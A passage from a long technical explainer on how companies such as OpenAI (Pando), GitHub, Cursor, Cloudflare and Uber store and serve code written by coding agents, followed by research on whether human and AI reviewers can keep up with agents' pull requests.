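But the reader's own record of `login` might still point to L1 at that moment. Textbook causal consistency would rule this out, because the second agent had seen `login` at L2 before it pushed. OpenNET describes Pando's guarantee as applying to individual branches, so relying on the stronger guarantee would be unwise.

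Giving up the single order hurts only programs that treat several branches as one snapshot. Suppose a company keeps its website on one branch and its phone app on another, and a release script updates both. A program that reads both branches might get the new website with the old app, and if the two have to match, the release will break for that program. The company can avoid this by putting both changes into one commit on one branch. That is easy in a monorepo, where the website and the app are already in the same repository, which is probably the main reason OpenAI could give up the single order.

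Anthropic handled the same problem by discouraging branches in Scion. OpenAI instead requires less agreement between servers about where refs point, so each agent can have as many branches as it needs without slowing down the others.

### What happens during a fetch

In an ordinary fetch, the client sends the server the IDs of the commits it wants and the commits it has. The server starts from the wanted commits, follows their parents, trees and blobs, leaves out everything the client already has, and compresses the rest into a new packfile for that client. Uber's *gitfarm as a service* reports that cloning the company's Go monorepo takes about 15 minutes and uses around 6 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and over 40 gigabytes of disk space on the receiving side. Shallow and partial clones reduce the amount of data, but the server still has to find the objects and build a pack for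 every request.

An ordinary web cache can't do this work. It stores files that are the same for everyone who requests them, such as photographs, but two clients with slightly different histories need different packs. Datadog rejected a cache for this reason.

Pando avoids most of the work of serving a download by reusing the packs it already has. It finds the stored packs that contain the objects the client needs, then replies with an empty packfile and a list of links to those packs. This uses packfile-uri, an optional part of Git's protocol that lets a server tell a client to download packs from somewhere else. The client then downloads the packs from a cache in its own region. The packs never change, so the cache never has to check whether its copies are out of date. Nesbitt says the regional cache can answer more than 99% of downloads.

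Suppose the agent on `login` pushes a 20-kilobyte pack, which starts 50 test jobs on machines that already have a recent copy of `main`. The first machine may have to download the pack from the main storage, but the other 49 can get the same file from the cache. An ordinary server would work out what each machine lacked and build a separate pack for it.

The disadvantage is that a stored pack may not match a client's needs exactly. A client that lacks one object may have to download a pack that contains a hundred, so Pando saves processor time but uses some extra network traffic. This works well for a company whose machines are close to the cache, but it would be worse for a programmer on a slow connection at home.

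### Merging small packs into larger ones

Pando combines the small packs that clients push into larger ones in the background, and those into still larger ones. Without this, a new clone would soon have to download many thousands of tiny files. The arrangement is similar to a log-structured merge-tree, which databases have long used. OpenAI's monorepo has levels up to L4.

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that each level combines ten packs from the level below, and that 12,345 pushes have reached `main`. Without this background work, which OpenAI calls compaction, a new clone would need 12,345 packs. With it, the clone needs 15:

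| Level | Pushes in each pack | Packs a new clone needs | Pushes they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 to 10,000 |
| L3 | 1,000 | 2 | 10,001 to 12,000 |
| L2 | 100 | 3 | 12,001 to 12,300 |
| L1 | 10 | 4 | 12,301 to 12,340 |
| L0 | 1 | 5 | 12,341 to 12,345 |

A machine that already has the first 12,000 pushes can skip the top two rows and download 12 packs instead of 345. A machine that is one push behind needs only the last small pack. This is why Nesbitt compares the levels to a skip list, a data structure that lets a program jump over long stretches of a list and then take smaller steps near its target.

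The scheme works best if Pando keeps the small packs for a while after combining them. A machine at push 11,950 could then download just the small packs for the next 50 pushes, instead of an L3 pack with 1,000 pushes' worth of objects. Keeping both versions stores some objects several times, but object storage is cheap compared with the fast disks of a system like Spokes. Larger packs also compress better, because Git has more similar files to compare when it looks for deltas.

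### How Pando performs at OpenAI

OpenAI has used Pando for real work since April 2026. The company says that the median push takes nearly 80% less time than before. Merges have also become more reliable. InfoQ's *OpenAI Scales Git for Coding Agents with Pando* (2026) attributes the faster pushes to independent branch updates and pack reuse. Pack reuse speeds up pushes only indirectly, by reducing the servers' work on fetches.

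The old system was failing under its load, so almost any server with enough capacity would have improved on it. We can't tell from the 80% figure how Pando would compare with a well-run Spokes or with a write-ahead log on the same machines. OpenAI runs all of its development on Pando, which is better evidence that the design works.

Pando sends out close to a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of Git data a day, and Park gives a peak of more than 57 terabytes in one hour. A petabyte would be about 50 billion packs of 20 kilobytes, far more than agents could plausibly fetch in a day, so most of the traffic must come from much larger packs. These probably go to new sandboxes and test machines that start with no copy of the repository, so Pando sends the same history again and again. The traffic is also fairly even, with the peak only about a third above the average of 42 terabytes an hour. Programmers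 who all work office hours would produce a much sharper peak, while automated jobs can run all night.

The regional caches matter most at this volume. If they serve 99% of requests and the other 1% are of average size, the main storage has to supply only about 10 terabytes a day.

Pando doesn't reduce the amount of data a client has to keep. *Dimensions of scale in Git*, a chapter from an online book about monorepos, distinguishes the size of a repository's packfiles from the sizes of its working files and index. A full clone from Pando still downloads the whole history, and the sandbox still has to write all the current files to its disk. A faster download shortens only the first of these steps. Scion does reduce the data, since its client keeps only the files it needs.

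### Ten weeks, mostly with Codex

OpenAI went from a design to a server in daily use in ten weeks, so the work probably began in late January or February 2026. One engineer designed the system, and a team of Codex agents wrote most of the code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

Agents can write a server like this quickly, but mistakes in its design may appear only when two pushes and a crash happen in an unlucky order, which ordinary tests rarely produce. The team therefore also used TLA+ and Lean, according to OpenNET. TLA+ is a language for describing a system's steps so that a program can check what happens when they occur in different orders. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A team can use these tools to show, for instance, that a design never publishes a ref before its objects are available. Checking that the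 Rust code follows the design still requires tests or further proofs.

OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in this story. Ten weeks is still plausible, because the design leaves much of the hardest work to existing systems. Object storage stores the packs durably, the distributed database orders competing updates to a ref, and Git's own client does the rest on the user's machine. Scion took five months, but its team also had to write a new client and a code review tool.

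### What OpenAI has given back to Git

Packfile-uri existed before Pando, but OpenAI needed it to work for every fetch of a very large repository, and had to repair and extend it. Nesbitt reports that fixes to these downloads have gone to the Git project, and that OpenAI's public version of Git contains further changes, such as downloading and indexing several packs at once. Indexing a pack means building a table of where each object is in it. A client that needs 15 packs can now index the first while the others are still arriving.

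OpenNET also lists a change called "explicit haves", which lets a client specify more exactly which objects it already has. This should reduce unnecessary downloads caused by reusing whole packs. Other patches help find network problems and slow operations. OpenAI has offered these changes to the Git project, whose developers decide what to accept.

Most Git users will gain little from the download patches for now, because the patches help only when a server sends links to stored packs. OpenAI has not published Pando's own code, but it has not ruled that out and is considering whether to let others use the technology. It also wants to use Pando to coordinate large groups of agents that change the same code in real time.

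### One huge repository or millions of small ones

Pando's main advantage would be of little use to a typical Code Storage customer. The bakery's website has one or two agents working on it at a time, so their pushes rarely have to wait for each other, and keeping a single order for the whole repository causes almost no delay. Lovable had difficulty creating millions of repositories and then storing the ones that nobody opens again, and a server that handles 1,000 pushes to one repository well isn't necessarily good at that.

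Part of Pando's design might still suit small repositories. In a system like it, an idle repository would be a few packs in object storage and a few rows in a database. That would answer Martí's objection to using Spokes for throwaway projects, and the system might not need to thaw anything when the bakery's owner came back in June.

Pando's read path would suit Code Storage less well. Pando is fast because it sends whole packs to clients that have a disk and can unpack them. An app builder that uses Code Storage often has no clone. It requests one page, a search result or a diff, and the server has to find the right objects in the packs, rebuild them from their deltas and respond in a fraction of a second. If Code Storage sent a link to a packfile instead, the builder's server would have to do the work that the builder pays Pierre to do.

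## How do other companies store and serve agents' code?

GitHub hosts both very busy monorepos and a huge number of small projects, and it must keep all of them available while it replaces its underlying system. OpenAI only had to move its own engineers and agents to Pando.

### GitHub's growth and its redesign

In April 2026 GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, published an update on the service's availability. *Ninety million pull requests* (Brightmoor, 2026), a post on a personal blog, highlights the update's main figures of 90 million merged pull requests a month, 1.4 billion commits and 20 million new repositories. Fedorov attributed the growth to agents and said it had sped up sharply since mid-December. GitHub had started planning for ten times its capacity in October 2025 and had since raised the target to 30 times.

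If its weekly rate holds, Lovable creates about 34 million repositories a month on Code Storage, more than all GitHub users created in a month that spring. But many of Lovable's repositories are presumably small and soon go idle, so their number is a poor measure of the load on a Git host.

Commits are a better measure. GitHub received 7.4 billion in September 2026, or about 2,900 a second. Hüber's *GitHub*, on the German site ComputerBase, puts this at five times the number a year earlier, while Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* puts it at six times. These multiples imply 1.2 to 1.5 billion commits in September 2025, about the same as Fedorov's figure for the following spring. Unless GitHub changed how it counts, nearly all of the growth came in the five months after April.

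听雨 reports that GitHub has added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of fast storage this year. But extra machines help only if the work can spread across them. *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* (Celenza, 2026) explains that writes are accelerating and can strain systems that every repository depends on. Martí describes one such system, a database in Spokes that records which servers hold each repository and a checksum for every copy. Each push changes the checksums, so pushes to unrelated repositories add load to the same database.

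Pushes to different branches of one repository also had to run one at a time because Spokes locked all of the repository's copies for each ref update, a GitHub engineer explained in a comment quoted by Willison (2021).

That queue became a bigger problem when GitHub started moving to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. White and Dye (2026) report in *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* that GitHub has copied 99.99999% of its repositories there. At that rate, a host with a billion repositories would have about 100 left to move. In a statement in ServerNews' *GitHub перевела 99,99999 % репозиториев в облако Azure* (2026), GitHub says the remaining repositories are among the most heavily used on the platform, and that the only obstacle to moving them is a 25-millisecond round trip.

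With that delay, an update that involves both GitHub's own data centers and Azure takes at least 100 milliseconds if Spokes still needs four round trips for each ref update, as it did in 2017. A repository that handles one update at a time can then accept at most ten a second.

GitHub's solution is a separate quorum for each ref. The servers vote on `login` and `search` independently, so each update still takes a tenth of a second but doesn't have to wait for the other. GitHub (2026) says that the new architecture will let thousands of agents push to a single repository at once. As with Pando, separate quorums don't help agents that are all trying to update `main`.

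Like Pando, it may also let a program see two branches as they were at different moments. OpenAI could check its release scripts for this problem before switching. GitHub's customers have written an unknown number of programs over 18 years, and some may rely on a single order of updates without their owners knowing. GitHub may therefore need extra safeguards, at least for pushes that update several branches together.

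The redesign also covers reads. In Spokes, the servers that store a repository also answer its clones and fetches, so a company that starts thousands of test jobs can slow its own pushes. LeMagIT's *Face à la surcharge de l’IA agentique, GitHub accélère la réarchitecture* (2026) reports that GitHub began with the replication system and plans to separate repository storage from the processing of Git commands. With the data in object storage, GitHub can add machines for reads without adding servers that must vote on every push.

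GitHub expects the separation to raise total throughput 35-fold, according to Hüber. That would be enough for a little over two years if commits keep growing fivefold a year, or about 11 months if they grow as fast as they seem to have since April.

### GitHub's outages

It is harder to establish that agents cause GitHub's outages than that they cause its growth. A serious incident on 23 April 2026 came from a defect in the merge queue, the feature that tests pull requests together and merges them in order. Brightmoor considers the incident unrelated to load. When a group contained more than one pull request and the project used squash merges, which turn a whole branch into one commit, GitHub produced incorrect commits that undid earlier changes on the main branch.

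In the bakery's repository, one pull request could correct the price of a loaf and the next could add a page of cakes, but the commit for the cakes would also put the old price back. Nobody would see a conflict or an error. GitHub discovered the problem after three and a half hours, only when customers reported it. The lost changes remain in the history, so a team that notices can restore them.

GitHub had a longer outage on 17 August, which lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, according to 听雨. On 3 November it recorded two incidents, one of which affected Git operations, and the next day some requests involving pull requests failed or were slow. GitHub counts eight incidents with degraded performance in October. 听雨 gives no causes for the August and November outages. Agents may have contributed, but GitHub was also moving to another cloud and rebuilding its storage, and either project could cause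 an outage without extra traffic.

### Why Git servers need local disks

GitHub's history explains why nearly all of these companies still keep ordinary repositories on fast disks somewhere in their systems. Martí writes that a company can spread a repository over many machines by distributing the filesystem, the packfiles, or Git's individual objects.

GitHub first tried working at the filesystem level, so that its website could keep reading repositories as if they were on its own disk. NFS, a standard way to share files over a network, was slow and unreliable for this purpose, so GitHub quickly gave up on it. Systems that copied disks block by block were no better. Git relies on locking, reading and writing files as quickly as on a laptop, and a network is too slow for that.

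Packfiles make this worse because the objects a server needs to show a single file may be far apart in the packfile. The server has to finish each read to find out where the next one should be, so it can't request everything at once. Caching the whole packfile locally would solve this, but not when hundreds of thousands of repositories share one filesystem.

Engineers at Google tried the opposite approach and stored each object separately in a distributed hash table, a database spread over many machines that finds a value by its key. Git's IDs make natural keys, and everyday operations worked well enough, but cloning didn't. Git clients still needed packfiles, so the server had to collect and pack all the objects for every clone, and Google abandoned the design.

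Distributing whole packfiles avoids both problems, and Spokes, Pando and Cursor's system all do this in some form. Scion works without packfiles, so the failed attempts don't rule out every other design. But Anthropic had to write a new client for Scion, and a company that sells hosting has to support the Git programs its customers already use.

### Continuity, Cursor's storage system

Cursor's system, Continuity, uses a write-ahead log, one of the two designs that OpenAI rejected for Pando. The log is stored in S3 and is the authoritative record, so a server can delete its own copy of a repository and rebuild it from the log.

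When an agent pushes, the server writes the packfile to its own disk and uploads it to S3 at the same time, but the push is not yet visible. The server then locks the branch in its local copy, checks that the branch still points to the expected commit, and adds the push to an index file in S3. It tells the agent that the push succeeded only after updating the index file.

Normally one server handles all of a repository's pushes, but Continuity doesn't depend on this. Suppose that after a network failure, servers A and B both accept pushes to the bakery's repository, and both have read version 7 of the index. S3 can be told to replace a file only if it hasn't changed since a given version. Server A uses this to replace version 7 with version 8. When server B tries to do the same, its write fails because the index is no longer at version 7. B has to download version 8, apply A's push to its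 own copy and try again. If both pushes were meant to move `main` from the same commit, B now finds that `main` has moved and rejects the push it received.

This removes the need for a vote and for the database that records where each repository is. Every server can use a repository's ID and the list of working servers to calculate which server should handle that repository. If two servers briefly disagree, retries take some time, but no commits are lost.

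Before serving a clone or fetch, a server checks S3 to see whether its copy matches the latest index, and downloads whatever is missing. A busy monorepo can have hundreds of copies, while a small project needs only one. An idle project doesn't need any, because Continuity can delete it from the disk and rebuild it from the log at the next request. Code Storage also archives idle repositories, but only after a week.

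Like Pando, Continuity combines small packfiles into larger ones, which takes a lot of processor time. In Spokes, every server does this for its own copy of the repository, and if two start at the same time, the repository may become overloaded. In Continuity, one server combines the packfiles and uploads the result to S3, and the others download it.

A single log limits the push rate because all pushes to a repository have to go through one index file. If each update of that file took 50 milliseconds, a server that published one push per update could accept only 20 a second. Continuity therefore publishes several pushes in one update. In tests with Cursor's own monorepo, it sustained up to 120 pushes a second on standard S3 and more than 300 on a faster version, S3 Express One Zone. The faster version keeps data in a single zone of Amazon's data centers, so the data is less protected if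 that zone fails. Read capacity grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to 100, without slowing pushes.

These numbers, which Cursor measured on its own system, weaken OpenAI's case against a single log. At 120 pushes a second, 1,000 simultaneous pushes would take about 8 seconds, and at 300 a second they would take a little over 3 seconds. Few companies can be near a limit of 10 million pushes a day. For most companies, a log that shows everyone the same sequence of events is probably worth more than the extra speed of Pando's independent refs.

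Cursor can also use the complete log for repairs. It can reconstruct any earlier state of a repository, including the state just before a bug damaged it, and tell whether a push or a repacking caused the damage.

Microsoft was putting packfiles in object storage before Cursor or OpenAI did. Martí points out that its Azure DevOps product stores packfiles there and refs in a relational database, an arrangement close to Pando's. Martí grants that this works very well, but doesn't want to operate the database.

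GitLab is considering a similar move. Its servers currently run Git commands and also store the authoritative copy of each repository on their disks, so GitLab can't add processors without adding storage. *Scaling Git* (pks-gitlab, 2026) proposes moving the authoritative copy to object storage and keeping only a cache on the servers, but GitLab has not committed to the design.

### Origin

Cursor sells access to Continuity through Origin, a hosting service that opened for early testing on 17 August 2026, three days after SpaceX completed its acquisition of Cursor. 听雨 describes two ways to use Origin. A team can host a new project there from the start and push, review and merge code without GitHub. A team with an existing project can keep it on GitHub and synchronize a copy to Origin. Comments written in Cursor then also appear on GitHub, and GitHub's version of the code remains authoritative.

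The second option resembles Code Storage's link to GitHub and also leaves the team dependent on GitHub. But it is much easier to try, since the team doesn't have to move its discussions and automated builds on the first day.

Origin competes with GitHub more directly than Code Storage does. It has web pages for programmers and code review, and it comes from a company whose editor they may already use. An app builder could use Origin's API but wouldn't need most of its other features.

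### Cloudflare Artifacts

Cloudflare's Artifacts is the closest rival to Code Storage. A program that runs on Cloudflare's platform can create a repository in one call and pass the result to an agent:

```ts
const repo = await env.AGENT_REPOS.create("bakery-session-41");
return { remote: repo.remote, token: repo.token };
```

When Artifacts creates a repository, it returns an address and an access token. Mulroy and colleagues show how an agent can combine the two to clone the repository with ordinary Git. Code Storage differs mainly in that Pierre's customers sign their own tokens and can make new ones without contacting the service.

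Artifacts can also import an existing project. The program gives the address of a GitHub repository and the name of a branch, and Artifacts copies the project into a new repository. The agent can then push any changes there without affecting the original.

Cloudflare separates its own agents this way, with a repository for each session, whereas Code Storage recommends ephemeral branches inside a shared one.

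Suppose the bakery's app builder has three agents each try to fix the order form. With Artifacts, it would make three repositories, and each agent's token would open only its own. An agent that deleted every branch would destroy only its own attempt. With Code Storage, the three agents share one repository, so the builder has to restrict each token to the right branch, and a mistake could let one agent overwrite another's work.

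Comparing and combining the attempts is easier in a shared repository. The builder can request the diff between any two commits and promote the winner with one call. With three repositories, a program first has to fetch the winning commits from one and push them to another, which means moving a lot of data if the agents made many commits or added large files. Branches therefore suit several attempts at the same code, while separate repositories suit sessions that will mostly stay separate, such as a personal assistant's conversations.

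Existing Cloudflare customers have a clear reason to choose Artifacts, since the example above needs no other supplier. If they later left, they could easily move their files, because any Git client can clone them, but they would have to rewrite the calls that create repositories and issue tokens.

### Serving code without replacing the host

A company can also reduce the load on its Git host without moving its code. Entire, the startup of GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke, opened a preview of such a service to a waiting list on 8 July 2026. According to Entire (2026), a team keeps its repository on GitHub and mirrors it in one step, and its agents then clone and fetch from a mirror in the United States, the European Union or Australia.

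SiliconANGLE's *Ex-GitHub chief’s Entire opens distributed Git network for the AI agent era* (2026) explains that this keeps agents from hitting GitHub's rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can make. Entire offers the same solution as Anthropic's mirrors, but as a service. Anthropic merged changes fast enough to outgrow this solution, but few of Entire's customers will.

Programs that use Uber's GitFarm, which the company described in April 2026, don't have to clone repositories. Many of Uber's internal services need to read or change code in its monorepos, sometimes only a line in a settings file. GitFarm gives such a service a usable checkout in under a second, whereas a clone can take 15 minutes.

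GitFarm saves time by cloning repositories in advance. Each GitFarm server keeps one bare clone of each repository, which contains the objects and refs but no working files. When somebody pushes to the main Git server, a message triggers GitFarm to fetch the new commits. Uber also synchronizes the clones periodically, presumably to catch any changes missed because a message was lost.

When a request arrives, GitFarm connects the prepared repository to a sandbox and runs the Git commands there, with the permissions of the service that sent them. To change the settings file, a service could create a branch, edit the file, commit it and push the branch to the main server. The service can send all these commands over one connection, so the sandbox and its unfinished work stay in place between them. GitFarm then discards the sandbox.

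Running commands for other programs is risky because a Git command can start more programs and read files it shouldn't. The sandbox limits the damage from a faulty or malicious request. GitFarm also runs different kinds of work on separate groups of servers, so a burst of heavy jobs doesn't delay the quick ones.

Code Storage's interface also lets a program work on a repository without cloning it, but it offers a fixed set of calls, such as searching the repository or creating a commit. GitFarm runs actual Git commands, which is more flexible, and an agent that knows Git would need little instruction, but each request occupies a sandbox. A single `create_commit` call is simpler for an app builder that only needs to save one edited page.

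GitFarm reduces clones but not pushes, because every change still goes to Uber's main Git server, which accepts or rejects it. A company whose servers can't handle its agents' writes would need a different solution, such as GitHub's separate quorums or Cursor's log.

The table compares these systems with Code Storage and Pando.

| System | What it stores | For whom | How it orders writes | Can outsiders buy it? |
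|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Storage | Repositories on several servers, with idle ones in an archive | Products whose agents create code | By majority vote, probably one ref update at a time in each repository | Yes |
| GitHub's new design | Repositories on several servers, with object storage for reads | Programmers and their agents | By a separate vote for each ref | Yes, as GitHub introduces it |
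| Cursor's Origin | A log of pushes in object storage, with repositories on disk as copies | Programming teams and their agents | In one log for each repository | In early testing since August 2026 |
| Cloudflare Artifacts | Often one repository for each agent session | Companies that build agents | Sessions have separate repositories, so pushes rarely compete | Yes |
| Uber's GitFarm | Ready copies of repositories from another server | Uber's internal services | The main Git server decides | No |
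| OpenAI's Pando | Packfiles in object storage and refs in a database | OpenAI's engineers and agents | Only pushes to the same ref compete | No |

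## Can people still review what agents write?

A faster Git server can deliver an agent's change in seconds, but hours may pass before anyone reads it. The reviewer has to check whether the change solves the right problem, works in cases the tests don't cover, and fits the rest of the project, because the team will maintain it long after the agent's session ends.

A diff doesn't always contain everything a reviewer needs. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes an agent's pull request that edited a project's documentation. A reviewer suggested giving more prominence to another version of a function because people used it more often, and that version was in a file the agent hadn't touched. Among 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, since Farrag's method misses many references. Such comments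 were more common in larger repositories, and people's pull requests showed a similar pattern.

Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that reviewers used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. Agents write code much faster than anyone can read it. Suppose a team can review 20 pull requests a day and receives 18. If agents raise the number by a third, to 24, the team falls behind by 4 a day and has 80 waiting after 20 working days.

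### Review at companies

*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes a study of the effects of coding agents by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. They used records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. After a firm adopted coding agents, its pull requests rose by 35.7%, but the tasks it finished rose by only 13.7%. The time from submitting a pull request to approval grew by 56.1%. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and reviewers spent longer on each one.

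Hiring more reviewers is a slow remedy, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Chen and Stratton estimate that the firms instead moved people from coding to review, which cut labor on coding by 22.7% and raised labor on review by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to the large number of changes by approving them without really reading them, but he withdrew the claim after seeing these results.

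Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reports worse outcomes. In two years of data from 22,000 developers, median review time rose fivefold, 31% more pull requests merged without any review, and bugs per developer rose by 54%. Some of the extra bugs may come from extra code, but Faros also reports that incidents per pull request more than tripled, which volume can't explain. Both studies could be right, since Chen and Stratton's data doesn't include incidents. Their design is better for isolating the effect of AI, because the firms adopted it at different times and the economists could compare them.

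Changes are also getting larger. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of lines in a typical human-submitted change at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

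Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a pull request addressed the right problem. The median respondent reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week. Earlier research cited in Houck's *What are code reviews even for?* (2026) suggests that developers want to spend much less time on it, about 7% of their time, or under 3 hours of a 40-hour week.

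Developers who used AI to review code didn't find it any easier to keep up with the volume. The tools may still help, since the most overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to try them. Respondents rated some other remedies highly, such as having authors check their agents' work before asking a colleague to review it.

### Agents' pull requests in open source

Most studies of open-source projects draw on AIDev, the collection of 932,791 agent-written pull requests that Ogenrwot and Businge used to measure conflicts. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) takes 33,596 of them from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), adds 4,027 written by people, and follows the merged ones for 90 days. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. The last column counts reverts, commits that undo an earlier change.

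| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Median changed lines | Followed by a revert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Codex's 83% probably leaves out many bad attempts, because users could read the diff before opening a pull request. The ranking also varies between studies, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the highest acceptance rate for Claude. Companies may also accept less. Dan Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the human rate among customers of LinearB, which sells tools for measuring engineering work.

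The low revert rate for Codex is weaker evidence than it looks. Kraishan searched for revert messages in later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, but a revert found this way may have undone someone else's work. The human pull requests also came from 810 repositories, while Codex's came from many others as well, and projects differ in how often they revert changes.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) avoided the second problem by comparing agents and people within the same repositories. They looked for later pull requests that fixed faults in earlier ones, and used a model to classify the candidates after checking its classifications against their own. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, against 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95%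 confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Codex had the highest rate of the five agents over the study's full period, at 5.5%, although it had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data. Both results can be true, because a team that repairs a small fault has no reason to revert the whole change.

Half of these fixes came within a week. The agent that had made the mistake wrote 69.6% of them, so a fault doesn't always take a person much work to fix. But someone has to notice it first, and faults that nobody found couldn't be included in the study.

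Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Review seems to have become more common since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests without a review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. Agents' pull requests still merged faster than people's in every month of the study. Even when a pull request has no recorded review, the developer who gave the agent its task may have read the diff before opening the pull request.

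Nearly all of this data on later faults comes from 2025 agents, and current agents are much stronger. Whether they make fewer mistakes per change is hard to predict, because people also give them larger and harder tasks.

### Trees, Diffs and Highlights

Good tools can at least show reviewers where the changes are. Pierre's Trees library, which the Codex app uses for its file list, can mark files as added, modified or deleted, and marks any folder that contains a changed file, according to Pierre Computer Company's *Trees*. If an agent changes five files out of 3,000, the reviewer can follow the marks to each one. She can also check the unchanged files nearby for functions the agent should have reused.

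Diffs can show a change in one column or with the two versions side by side. Its Edit mode lets a reviewer correct a line directly in the diff, so fixing a misspelled word doesn't require writing a comment and waiting for a new version, or opening the file in another program. Pierre Computer Company lists undo history, search within the file and markers for likely mistakes among Edit mode's features.

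Highlights, a newer library, colors code by its role, so that names, text and commands are easy to tell apart. According to OpenAI, it updates the colors as a developer or an agent writes code. A user can therefore read an agent's code comfortably before it is finished and stop the agent if it has misunderstood the task. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether the Codex app already uses Edit mode or Highlights.

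Very large diffs can overwhelm a browser, which has to keep track of every element on a page. Coloring the code makes this worse because one line becomes many elements. In *On Rendering Diffs*, Pierre engineer amadeus (2026) describes how CodeView, a component of Diffs, solves this by drawing only the lines near the visible part of the page.

CodeView first estimates the height of the whole diff, so that the scrollbar behaves as if everything were there:

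```text
height = (line height × number of lines) + (separator height × number of changed blocks)
```

A diff with 100,000 lines of 20 pixels each and 500 blocks with 30-pixel separators would be 2,015,000 pixels tall, but a 1,000-pixel window fits only 50 lines. CodeView draws those and a few more, and replaces them as the reviewer scrolls. It shows new lines as plain text first, then adds the colors once a background process has computed them.

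If she scrolls faster than the browser can draw, CodeView keeps the last drawn lines at the edge of the window until the next ones are ready, instead of showing a blank page. Very fast scrolling in Safari can still leave gaps. If long lines or comments make a file taller than estimated, CodeView adjusts the scroll position so that the line she is reading stays in place.

The browser still has to load all the text, even when it draws less of it. The diff between versions 6 and 7 of the Linux kernel contains more than 700 megabytes of text. CodeView at first needed 2.4 gigabytes of memory for this diff. Pierre cut that to 1.15 gigabytes by removing a second copy of the original text that CodeView had accidentally kept in memory.

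None of this makes people read faster. Reading the 100,000-line diff at one second per line would take almost 28 hours, so a reviewer still has to decide which parts to read and which to trust without reading.

### Codex as a reviewer

Codex can also do some of the reviewing. Once a team turns the feature on, Codex reviews a pull request when someone comments `@codex review`, or reviews every new one automatically. According to OpenAI, it reports only problems of the two highest priorities, P0 and P1, on GitHub. A team can add its own guidelines to `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for agents, which is useful for facts that aren't clear from the code. *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026), a post on Vaughan's blog, gives the example of a data field labeled "experimental" even though three other services already depend on it.

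OpenAI deliberately made the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of a comment as:

```text
P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose a correct review comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes through lost concentration and trust. Each comment then saves 15 minutes on average if half are correct, but wastes 6 minutes if only a fifth are. Comments break even when about 29% are correct.

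Checking a comment can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher recalls rejecting a comment from Codex and needing an hour to discover that it was right. Spending an hour would wipe out the benefit in the example above, but it would be worthwhile for a bug that could bring down a service.

Codex commented on 36% of the pull requests that its own cloud agent had written, and 46% of those comments led to code changes, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people. The data is from 2025, when the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. But a comment that leads to a change doesn't necessarily improve the program. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models tend to criticize correct code. An author may accept a wrong comment just to finish. *Cross-Model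 LLM Code Review* (2026) judges a reviewer by whether the final program works better, and counts the faults the reviewer introduces separately from those it fixes.

Datadog tried a test closer to that standard. It reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents, had Codex review them, and asked the engineers responsible whether the comments would have made a difference. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that they would have in more than 10 cases, or about 22%. People had already approved all of these changes, so Codex found dangers that they had missed. However, the engineers knew what had gone wrong in each case, which makes it easier to recognize a comment as important. The test also couldn't show how many false alarms they would have to read for each useful warning.

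### Does a model miss its own mistakes?

The same underlying model writes code in Codex and reviews it. If it gets a library's behavior wrong while writing, it may make the same mistake while reviewing and miss the bug.

OpenAI's own data somewhat supports this worry. When Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on bugs people had already confirmed, it found a smaller share of them in code by Codex than in code by people. The gap widened when they gave the reviewer less computing time. They note that the test contains only bugs somebody had found, so it can't measure what people and models both miss. The difference between 46% and 53% also fits the worry, but it may instead reflect that people who delegate whole tasks to Codex are less inclined to act on comments.

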